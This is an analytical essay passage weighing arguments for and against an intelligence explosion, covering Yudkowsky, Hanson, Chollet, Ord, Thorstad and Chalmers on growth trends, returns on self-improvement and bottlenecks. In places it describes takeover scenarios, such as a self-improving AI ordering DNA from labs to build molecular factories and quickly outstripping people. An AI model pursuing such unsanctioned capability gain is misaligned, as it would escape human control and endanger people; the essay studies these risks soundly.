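Yudkowsky thinks people who forecast AI from past growth should plot products, such as economic output, against the optimisation power that went into making them, rather than against time.

While an optimiser's power stays constant, the two graphs have the same shape. Each century of natural selection, for example, adds about as much optimisation as the one before, so time is a reasonable measure of the optimisation put in. Once what an optimiser produces increases its own power, a year no longer represents a fixed amount of optimisation, and the curve over time must change even if the problems are as hard as before.

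Yudkowsky illustrates this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed v, the distance covered is x = vt, whose graph is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = ax, the distance grows exponentially, as x = x₀eᵃᵗ. He calls this folding the graph in on itself.

For the same reason, he objects to predicting one rate of growth for the next big invention, whatever it turns out to be. If it were a series of drugs that each added five points of IQ, he could believe that the world economy would start to double about every seven years, because the drugs would leave the basic process as it was. An AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code should have a quite different effect.

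Yudkowsky notes that progress can accelerate exponentially even with a fixed optimiser, if each new gene or piece of knowledge creates more opportunities for further improvement. Accelerating growth therefore doesn't show that the optimiser is improving. The acceleration of technology is compatible with his view that the brain has hardly changed, but it doesn't confirm it.

### Hanson's growth eras

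Hanson thinks there are precedents, and that they are major changes in economic growth. In a 2008 article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he distinguished three eras:

| Era | Time taken to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

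For foragers and early farmers, he used population as a measure of the economy. It grew from about 10,000 to 4 million people over roughly 2 million years of hunting and gathering.

Hanson suggested that another jump of the same size could make the economy double in a week to a month. His own figures give a slower rate of about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). Hanson expects extraordinary growth either way, and his dispute with Yudkowsky is mainly about whether the next change would resemble earlier ones and whether a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else. He gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

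Hanson also used the past to test Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the optimiser matter most, he argued, the greatest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, filamentous bacteria, single-celled organisms with nuclei, sexual organisms, and animals. At most two of these were changes to the optimiser. The speed-ups from humans, farming and industry also seemed similar in size, although under the theory the first should be by far the most important. Writing can hardly have caused farming, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote didn't help them grow food.

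Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He was interested in how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, and population can be a poor measure of that. A wolf that uses 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better may replace other wolves, but fewer of the new wolves can live on the same prey. Complexity is also hard to measure. A liver fluke goes through more life stages than a frog (in water, in a snail, on grass and in a sheep), but few people would call it more advanced.

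It had not occurred to Yudkowsky to count farming as a major innovation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he conceded that it was a turning point, but questioned whether a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had written that "everything proceeds faster" after a change to the optimiser. He asked why we should expect a speed-up from a self-improving AI if the historical speed-ups don't match those changes. Hanson wins this exchange. Yudkowsky can say that growth rates are a poor measure of optimisation, but then he can't use the historical speed-ups as strong support for his theory and has to rely on his argument about mechanism.

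### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's best argument against extending past trends comes from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Economists had observed this pattern while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to hold inflation down. When it allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the curve shifted. The Lucas critique is that a past pattern can fail when the mechanism behind it changes, so a forecast should start from that mechanism.

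Yudkowsky uses this to defend his objection to extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He once asked Kurzweil why a graph of computing power continued along the same curve past the point where $1,000 would buy a computer a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the trend depends on how fast engineers can solve the problems of making chips.

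Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the second doubling would take 9 months, the third 4.5 months, and so on. The speed would become infinite after 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months. In continuous form, let s be the time that the researchers experience and eˢ their speed. Then ds/dt = eˢ, and their speed is 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite at a finite time c. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, since physical limits would prevent it. He concludes from the calculation only that progress should speed up.

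This argument is convincing if we consider only speed. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one could do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still took 18 months to design its next generation of chips. Experiments and factories would slow it down, but probably not by exactly enough to preserve the old trend.

The critique can't be used to estimate how much faster progress would be. It is also weaker against Hanson's position than against Kurzweil's, because Hanson's model of an economy with emulated brains already predicts much faster growth. The model leaves out larger and better-designed minds, which Yudkowsky thinks would matter more than extra copies of emulated brains. Yudkowsky made this objection in a draft, and Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but still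 thought the omission made Hanson's estimates too low.

### Testing a theory on familiar cases

Hanson's deeper objection was to Yudkowsky's method. He argued that anyone can invent a new way of dividing up history, and that the only way to find out whether it is useful is to apply it where there is plenty of evidence. Similarly, an astronomer who thinks that a new kind of matter fills the distant voids of space should first try to find or make some nearby. Hanson took his own concepts from research on economic growth, which thousands of economists have tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his for himself. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson describes reliance on untested concepts as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

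Yudkowsky asked which concepts tested before human intelligence appeared would have let anyone predict its effects. Hanson admitted that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. Yudkowsky also argued that even an unprecedented event has familiar parts. Nothing before the first replicator resembled it, but its atoms behaved like all other atoms, and someone who understood them could in principle have predicted what followed.

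Yudkowsky grants that comparison with similar cases works better than detailed reasoning for many problems. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when they finished last year than by imagining each trip to the shops. This works because one year's shopping is much like the next, but when an event is of a new kind, people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil compares the intelligence explosion to Moore's law, Hanson compares it to the rise of farming and industry, and one online commenter compared it to beliefs that a new world was coming, which have never come true.

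*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes the same point by asking what rule of inference allows Hanson to extend his series. Two measured jumps are a weak basis for extrapolation, but Hanson never treated the pattern as certain to continue. In 2008 he estimated a 25–50% chance that it would fail. In a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), he protested that he had offered much more than a projection from the last three jumps.

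Both sides are therefore using concepts beyond the range in which anyone has tested them. But Hanson's demand is reasonable, because parts of Yudkowsky's theory can be tested on familiar cases. For example, Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution rises only with the logarithm of population size, up to a maximum, and said that researchers could check this in a laboratory. If the theory passed several such tests, it would deserve more trust when applied to AI.

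### Has one innovation ever done so much?

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to continue until it can take over most industries. Investors would want strong reasons to believe in such a plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them dramatically more productive, even at improving those tools.

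Hanson argues that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that even fire, writing and computers did not change the basic rate of economic growth, and that only a few innovations have, including whatever led to farming and to industry.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's inventions, such as the mouse, helped people edit text and share documents, but people still had to think of the next invention with the same brains. Yudkowsky said the important factor was how quickly a system's output becomes an input to it or changes its structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

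This answers the example but not the general point, because an AI might also need thousands of small improvements. Hanson has continued to see this as the main issue. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a small team that finds one big innovation in AI software and rapidly pulls ahead. The research group AI Impacts reports that Hanson would pay more attention to such scenarios if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains.

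If Hanson is right that improvements come in small pieces, one AI is less likely to suddenly overtake the world. But an intelligence explosion could still happen, because a large population of AIs could find thousands of small improvements together.

### Chollet: the loop is already running

François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, made almost the opposite objection in 2017. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that recursive self-improvement is common and doesn't lead to explosions. Better robots make better robots, empires use their power to gain more power, and investors earn money on what they have already earned. The most important case is civilisation, because Chollet holds that our ability to solve problems, including the problem of designing AI, lies mainly in books, computers and other shared tools rather than in our brains.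 People have been using those tools to make better ones for thousands of years, and he thinks better brains would not fundamentally change the process.

He also claims that the resulting progress is roughly linear. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although the later physicists had far more to work with. In his view, bottlenecks and opposing forces cancel out the benefit as a system improves. In Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson similarly treats companies as existing superintelligences that improve only slowly.

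In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that if "self-improving" covers every process with positive feedback, then the world is full of self-improvement, but a nuclear weapon also counts, because its neutrons release more neutrons. Some feedback loops run much faster than others, so the existence of slow ones doesn't show that a fast one is impossible or would behave the same way.

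To test the claim that brains don't limit progress, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers in a virtual world whose brains run a thousand times as fast. They have computers, but the computers are no faster than before, and the researchers can't do new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. But if brains didn't limit progress, it wouldn't speed up at all.

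Yudkowsky is also right that progress in general has not been linear. World output has grown exponentially, as Hanson's figures show. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but also disagrees with him here, because he thinks science has accelerated as scientists have used its results to make further discoveries. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, but he blames human bureaucracies and doubts that a single unified mind would have the same trouble. That is possible, but he gives little evidence for it, and recent science is still a case in which people reinvested their gains without getting faster returns.

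Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a machine can outpace civilisation. The program learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. This refutes any general claim that one system can't outdo humanity's accumulated work. But the rules of Go determine at once who has won, whereas a scientist may have to wait years for a result. AlphaGo Zero also had a protected level of its own, because people wrote its learning method and the program did not change it. Yudkowsky himself says it was nothing like a seed AI.

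Chollet's essay raises a harder problem for Yudkowsky than the examples of robots and investors suggest. In Premise 2, the brain is the optimiser and technology is its product. If the optimiser is instead a whole civilisation of brains, tools and institutions, then its products have been changing it all along.

### Two hard cases

Evolution raises a similar difficulty. A species' ability to produce useful variation, called its evolvability, can itself evolve. For example, some genes correct errors in copying DNA, so a mutation in one of them can change the rate of later mutations. Some bacteria with faulty repair genes mutate many times faster than their relatives and can adapt more quickly to new conditions. Other genes control the growth of whole body parts, so a small mutation can produce a longer, working limb. The products of natural selection have therefore continually affected how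 well it works, not just on the few occasions when something like sex appeared.

Evolution has been changing how it finds and judges improvements for a very long time. Yudkowsky could reply that its basic cycle has stayed the same, since organisms still vary, reproduce and compete. But we could describe a self-improving AI just as generally, as a system that proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps. That cycle would also stay the same, however thoroughly the AI rewrote itself, so at this level of description both processes have a protected level.

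Culture also changes how brains work. When people learn to read, part of their visual cortex becomes specialised for written words. Written numbers and algebra let an ordinary student solve problems that no one could have solved without them. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky himself suggests that evolution may have built children's basic control of thinking to rely on information from the people around them, because children reliably grow up among others. If so, part of what does the optimising in an adult brain comes from culture, which has changed enormously since the first farmers.

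Part of premise 2 still holds: the brain, a very important component of human achievement, has hardly changed. Achievement depends on both the brain and what people put into it, since a person without human culture achieves little and a chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't become a scientist. People have improved what they put into the brain for thousands of years, while its size, the speed of its neurons and its basic layout have stayed about the same. An AI might be able to improve all of these in itself.

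Even then, the AI might not rewrite all of itself. It needs a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement, and Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to preserve its goals when it modifies itself. Goals aren't part of the machinery that finds new designs, so keeping them fixed wouldn't restore a protected level in his sense. But it does mean that premise 5 is true only of the machinery that searches for improvements, and not of the goals that guide it.

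A self-improving AI therefore differs from earlier optimisation processes only in degree. Evolution and civilisation have both changed how they improve things, but slowly and incompletely, and evolution did so without foresight. An AI could examine far more of its own design, change it deliberately and use the result within hours. A difference that large could still produce an unprecedented kind of growth, so Yudkowsky is right that the historical record can't rule out an intelligence explosion. But access to every part of itself would not guarantee that an AI kept finding improvements, just as it doesn't guarantee this for Yampolskiy's self-optimising program.

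## The condition for an explosion and the evidence about returns

An AI that could change every part of itself might still find each improvement harder to reach than the last. Whether its intelligence explodes depends on its returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much problem-solving ability it gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* introduces the question with an analogy to a nuclear reactor.

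### The Chicago reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms, but many neutrons escape the pile first. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Each layer of bricks raised k, because it gave a neutron more uranium to hit on its way out.

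Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. As the team added layer 57, they held the reaction back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Then they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down.

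The loop existed before that last pull, since neutrons were already releasing neutrons. But a loop with k below 1 only multiplies what comes in from outside. If k is 0.9, one neutron from outside leads to ten in total, including itself, and then the chain dies out. Similarly, if human researchers improve an AI and k is 0.5, the AI's own improvements double the value of their work and then stop.

In Chicago k was 1.0006. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of the fragments that fission leaves behind. Without these delayed neutrons k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than they appeared. At a k of 1.0006, the neutron count doubles in about 1,155 generations. A generation, or one trip round the loop, averages about a tenth of a second with the delayed neutrons and a ten-thousandth without them. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons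 alone, the count would therefore have doubled about every tenth of a second.

An intelligence explosion therefore needs k to stay comfortably above 1 over many rounds, and the rounds have to be short. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold after a year with one that returns 0.1% every hour. If the investor can keep reinvesting the returns, the hourly one grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

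Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence that AI would behave the same way. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict which pull of the cadmium rod would start the reaction, and nobody understands thinking that well. An AI might also look for a way around an obstacle, which uranium cannot do.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky describes three cases, which he treats as points along a range:

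| Case | k | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Most searches need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, and the easy gains soon run out. | Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, so they aren't worth building. |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | The world economy reinvests its gains and grows roughly exponentially. Any one AI would be a small part of it. | Growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. |
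| Explosion | Well above 1, with short rounds | Evolution improved brains without sharply rising costs, and an AI could reinvest in a larger, faster or better-designed mind. | One AI, or a population of AIs, rapidly becomes far more capable than people. |

In the fizzle, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908. If the AI adds this to its original investment, the return becomes log(1,006.908), or 6.9146. Adding 6.9146 to the original investment instead raises the return by less than 0.00001.

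The returns stop so abruptly partly because the AI makes its main investment only once. If it kept working, and each round added the logarithm of the running total to that total, the fizzle would be a very slow climb instead of a halt. The returns would rise forever, but after a thousand rounds they would have gone from 6.9 to only about 9.1.

Some real processes do behave like this. The computing a chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. Chip-making doesn't fit the pattern. Intel has had to invest exponentially more in each generation of chips, but the chips' performance has also grown exponentially, and faster than the investment. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all returns on thinking, and that researchers should study each kind of investment separately.

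His example of an explosion follows the route described earlier, from better software to protein folding. Once the AI can predict the shapes of proteins, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and uses the results to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, but molecular factories have not followed. Getting from prediction to factories was evidently harder than his example made it sound, although AlphaFold was a specialised program not designed to build them.

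### What the growth equations mean

A simple equation can represent the range of cases:

dI/dt = c·Iᵃ

Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c sets the overall speed, and a determines how much being more intelligent helps with further improvement. With a = 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. With a = 0.5 it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and with a = 2 it improves four times as fast. If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1, the results are:

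| a | Solution | I at t = 2 | I at t = 10 | I at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.21 | 2.25 | 36 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.25 | diverges | no value |

With a = 2, intelligence is 10 at t = 9, 100 at t = 9.9 and 1,000 at t = 9.99. Intelligence eventually diverges like this for any a above 1, though it may take a long time. With a = 1.01, it would diverge at t = 1,000.

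With a = 0.5, improvement never stops, and each gain leads to slightly more than one further gain of the same size. But k keeps falling towards 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A k above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

A divergence in an equation doesn't mean anything physical becomes infinite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the past well, but birth rates fell, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The divergence showed that the model had to fail by 2026, but not what would replace it or how large the population would be by then.

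In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone who uses such models expects real infinities. A model could still describe growth over many orders of magnitude before it fails.

Ord also shows that the divergence depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in rounds, such as designing and training the next model. If each round takes one unit of time and a = 2, intelligence is only about 6.1 at t = 10 and about 16,000 at t = 15, which is still finite. A true divergence would require the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in the earlier example of researchers who run on the computers they improve.

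Real rounds are unlikely to keep shortening like this for long. Ord notes that an AI might change the software tools around itself in seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then settle into a fast exponential once rounds can't get much shorter, and finally level off.

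A measure can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at a task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only rises to 100 percent.

An intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's sense does not require intelligence to diverge. Exponential growth with short rounds would give fast, consistent returns, and so would a long enough period of faster-than-exponential growth that later stopped. A proof that nothing can become infinitely intelligent would not rule out either.

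### The proportionality thesis

David Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to a = 1 if every generation takes the same time. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence always lets a system design a successor with a further 10 percent gain, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine.

Growth can stall even if the gains shrink much more slowly than in the earlier example, where each was half the last. If each gain is nine-tenths of the previous one, so that the machines improve by 10 percent, then 9 percent, then 8.1 percent, intelligence never reaches three times its starting level, however many generations follow. The thesis therefore has to hold for enough steps to take the machines far beyond the human level.

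The thesis also doesn't account for time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. Checking that a change is an improvement may take longer as systems become more capable.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, similarly distinguishes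 the intelligence to do a task from the ability to improve that intelligence.

The distinction between intelligence and design ability matters less for an AI built specifically to do AI research, because its design ability is what improves. But the objection about easy early discoveries still applies, since we can't infer from Turing's success whether the thousandth improvement to an AI would bring as much as the first.

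### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from the evolution of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved hominid brains for about five million years, and the way it worked hardly changed.
2. Later improvements did not take far longer than earlier ones.
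3. So the cost of improving intelligence did not rise sharply between early hominids and modern humans.
4. A self-improving AI would face a similar or easier series of problems, but its own growing intelligence would do the work that natural selection did.
5. So once it was intelligent enough to make progress by itself, its progress should speed up.

The fossil dates seem to support premise 2. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, from *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later interval should have been much longer. One objection is that biologists chose where to draw the lines between species, and no one has measured how much intelligence increased in each interval. Yudkowsky replies that the record of tools, campfires and brain sizes looks like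 steady or slightly accelerating progress. His reply is reasonable but rough, because brain size leaves out the design of the brain, to which he himself attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

The size of the human brain does rule out one way an intelligence explosion could fail. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, so the advance from apes to people did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware. The brain also uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. When a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy, a species can save that energy or use it for more thinking. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, hominid brains should have shrunk as their design improved. They grew instead, which suggests that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable.

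#### Stronger selection

Premise 1 is harder to defend. Natural selection may not have changed in how it works, but it could have begun to act much more strongly on brains. As hominids did more with their intelligence, their reproductive success probably depended more on it. If selection for intelligence became a thousand times stronger while intelligence rose at a steady rate, each gain required far more selection than earlier gains did.

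Yudkowsky answers partly by pointing out that a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex, not the largely new organ one might expect after so much extra selection. His own account of evolution weakens this evidence. When one mutation is useful only in combination with another, it cannot spread until the other is common, so complicated new structures have to evolve step by step. Even intense selection would not produce a new kind of brain in a few hundred thousand generations.

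His other answer uses the mathematics of how mutations spread. If a new mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s in a population of N, then:

- the chance that it spreads to the whole population is about 2s
- if it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations

In a population of 100,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes the 768 generations mentioned earlier. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 percent and the time about 77,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is nearly two million years, longer than the interval between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. So the mutations that improved hominid brains must each have brought a fairly large benefit, and the benefit can't have fallen steeply as brains improved.

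The calculation is sound, but it sets a lower limit on reproductive benefit, not on gains in intelligence. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny difference in intelligence can have a large effect on the number of children. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have inflated the benefits. The limit also covers only the benefit of each mutation that spread, so useful mutations might have become much rarer while each successful one still gave a 3 percent advantage. That would also be diminishing returns, and the only evidence against it is the rough steadiness of the fossil record.

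He also argues that if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species are poisonous and none is far more poisonous than the rest. But modern humans once had close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, died out after modern humans reached Europe. The lack of rivals today might only show that humans displaced them.

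#### Gains that happen only once

The gap between people and chimpanzees might also overstate the benefit of better brains. People can pass on knowledge by talking and writing, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. If most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from this ability, an AI much more intelligent than we are can't get the same advantage over us from it, because we already have it.

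Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, but replies that our species is very young and has probably not crossed every important threshold. People can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, add neurons to their brains or rewrite their own thinking, and an AI might do all of these. But going from poor to perfect communication might bring much less than going from none to some. He grants that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

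Another worry is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily, because nobody is there to notice on planets where it failed to evolve. Yudkowsky borrows a comparison with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes at least ten hours. Among the few who succeed, each lock takes about the same time on average, even if one is ten times as hard as another. By this reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in our history should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only five million years, so it is unlikely to have included such a step. This defence works fairly well, though it does not show that the next step beyond humans would be easy.

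#### From evolution to AI

Premise 4 assumes that intelligence would be no harder for engineers, human or artificial, to improve than it was for natural selection. Engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never produces. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, but animals don't have them, because half a wheel is useless and evolution can't plan ahead. But natural selection could test its designs on millions of animals at once, while an AI might have to wait for each large experiment to finish.

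The fossil record also stops at humans, but Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence became much harder to increase just above our level. He points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains have about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Better minds are clearly possible, but we can't infer from this how hard they are to find.

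If premises 1 to 4 are all true, steady selection produced steady gains, so intelligence rose roughly in a straight line. If an AI's own intelligence took the place of selection, growth would become exponential, as in the wheelbarrow example. Faster growth than that would require returns that rose as brains improved, but stronger selection could explain any acceleration in the fossil record. So the argument supports a value near 1 for *a* over the range from apes to people. An AI could still improve much faster than hominids did, because it wouldn't need 25 years for each generation.

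### How capable the first machine would have to be

Good's explosion began with a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion requires much less. Natural selection can't write a paper on computer science, but it produced people after perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms had lived. An AI could be a worse designer than a human computer scientist and still make progress by trying far more designs. If it were a much better designer than natural selection, it could do this with far fewer designs than natural selection needed.

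He puts the upper end of the range at a machine as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but much faster and running in many copies. If that machine couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. The lower end is a slightly better optimising compiler. He guesses that the threshold lies somewhere in the middle, but says the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

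He expects most systems to fall either clearly below the threshold, where a system soon gets stuck without outside help, or clearly above it, where a system takes off. An AI that made slow, steady progress by itself would be approaching the point where progress becomes fast. This is true if returns keep up as the AI improves, as they do when a is 1 or more. With a = 0.5, a machine could improve steadily for a very long time and never take off.

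More hardware might be enough to carry a system over the threshold, much as more uranium bricks raised k. Better algorithms and extra hardware each make the other more useful. Yudkowsky sees no way to estimate how likely it is that more hardware would be enough.

### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks that the singularity hypothesis assumes too much about growth. He gives five reasons for doubt:

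- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than computing power.

He does not say that an explosion is physically impossible. His conclusion is that its defenders have not given enough evidence for it.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence rises as the design effort put into it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how strongly it resists improvement. If the AI supplies the effort and its recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers what happens if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The extra effort and the extra difficulty then cancel out, so growth is linear and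 there is no explosion. Benthall does not regard this as decisive, and it isn't, because recalcitrance might rise more slowly than intelligence, in which case growth would speed up.

#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of American drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. To keep Moore's law going in 2014, the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

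Walsh reports a similar idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, that the problems may get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them. Allen called this the "complexity brake". Even Yampolskiy (2017), who answers Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that improvements are likely to become rarer and smaller after the early, easy gains.

The evidence is good, but most of it comes from fields where the results, such as new drugs, can't do further research themselves. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that training 18 times as many human researchers takes years, whereas a company with human-level artificial researchers might start 18 times as many copies within hours or weeks. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware, investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At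 that rate, after about 15 months a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost.

Moore's law supports this reply better than it supports Thorstad. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace doubled only about four times. If the researchers had run on the chips, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the need for it. This comparison leaves out the cost of factories and the time needed to build them, and it assumes that more computing means more research. But it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping an explosion.

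Ord gives the general condition, using an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows to less than exponential. If A is instead the efficiency of AI systems that do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips, the number of artificial researchers rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β).

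Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which for AI research we can only learn by measurement. This calculation covers the labour explosion described earlier, so it leaves out any gain in intelligence.

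#### Bottlenecks

If an AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work of improving itself but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks at least one such bottleneck is likely, because making hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, which can't all become thousands of times faster overnight.

This is a serious problem for any loop that has to go through a chip factory. Yudkowsky agrees that waiting for new chips would be slow, so he expects an AI to improve its software and rent existing hardware first. A software loop has bottlenecks too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Genewein and colleagues think that extra artificial researchers would outweigh the growing difficulty of the thinking in research, but they exclude experiments and data collection from this argument. For example, an AI could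 propose new laws of nature very quickly but still have to wait for a chemical reaction to finish.

A bottleneck doesn't have to last, because an AI could find a way to speed up the slow tenth of the work or avoid it. If it could do neither, progress would speed up at most tenfold. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, as Ord notes, and it could be dangerous without being an intelligence explosion.

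#### More computing, a little more intelligence

Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He also notes that the transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he finds hard to believe.

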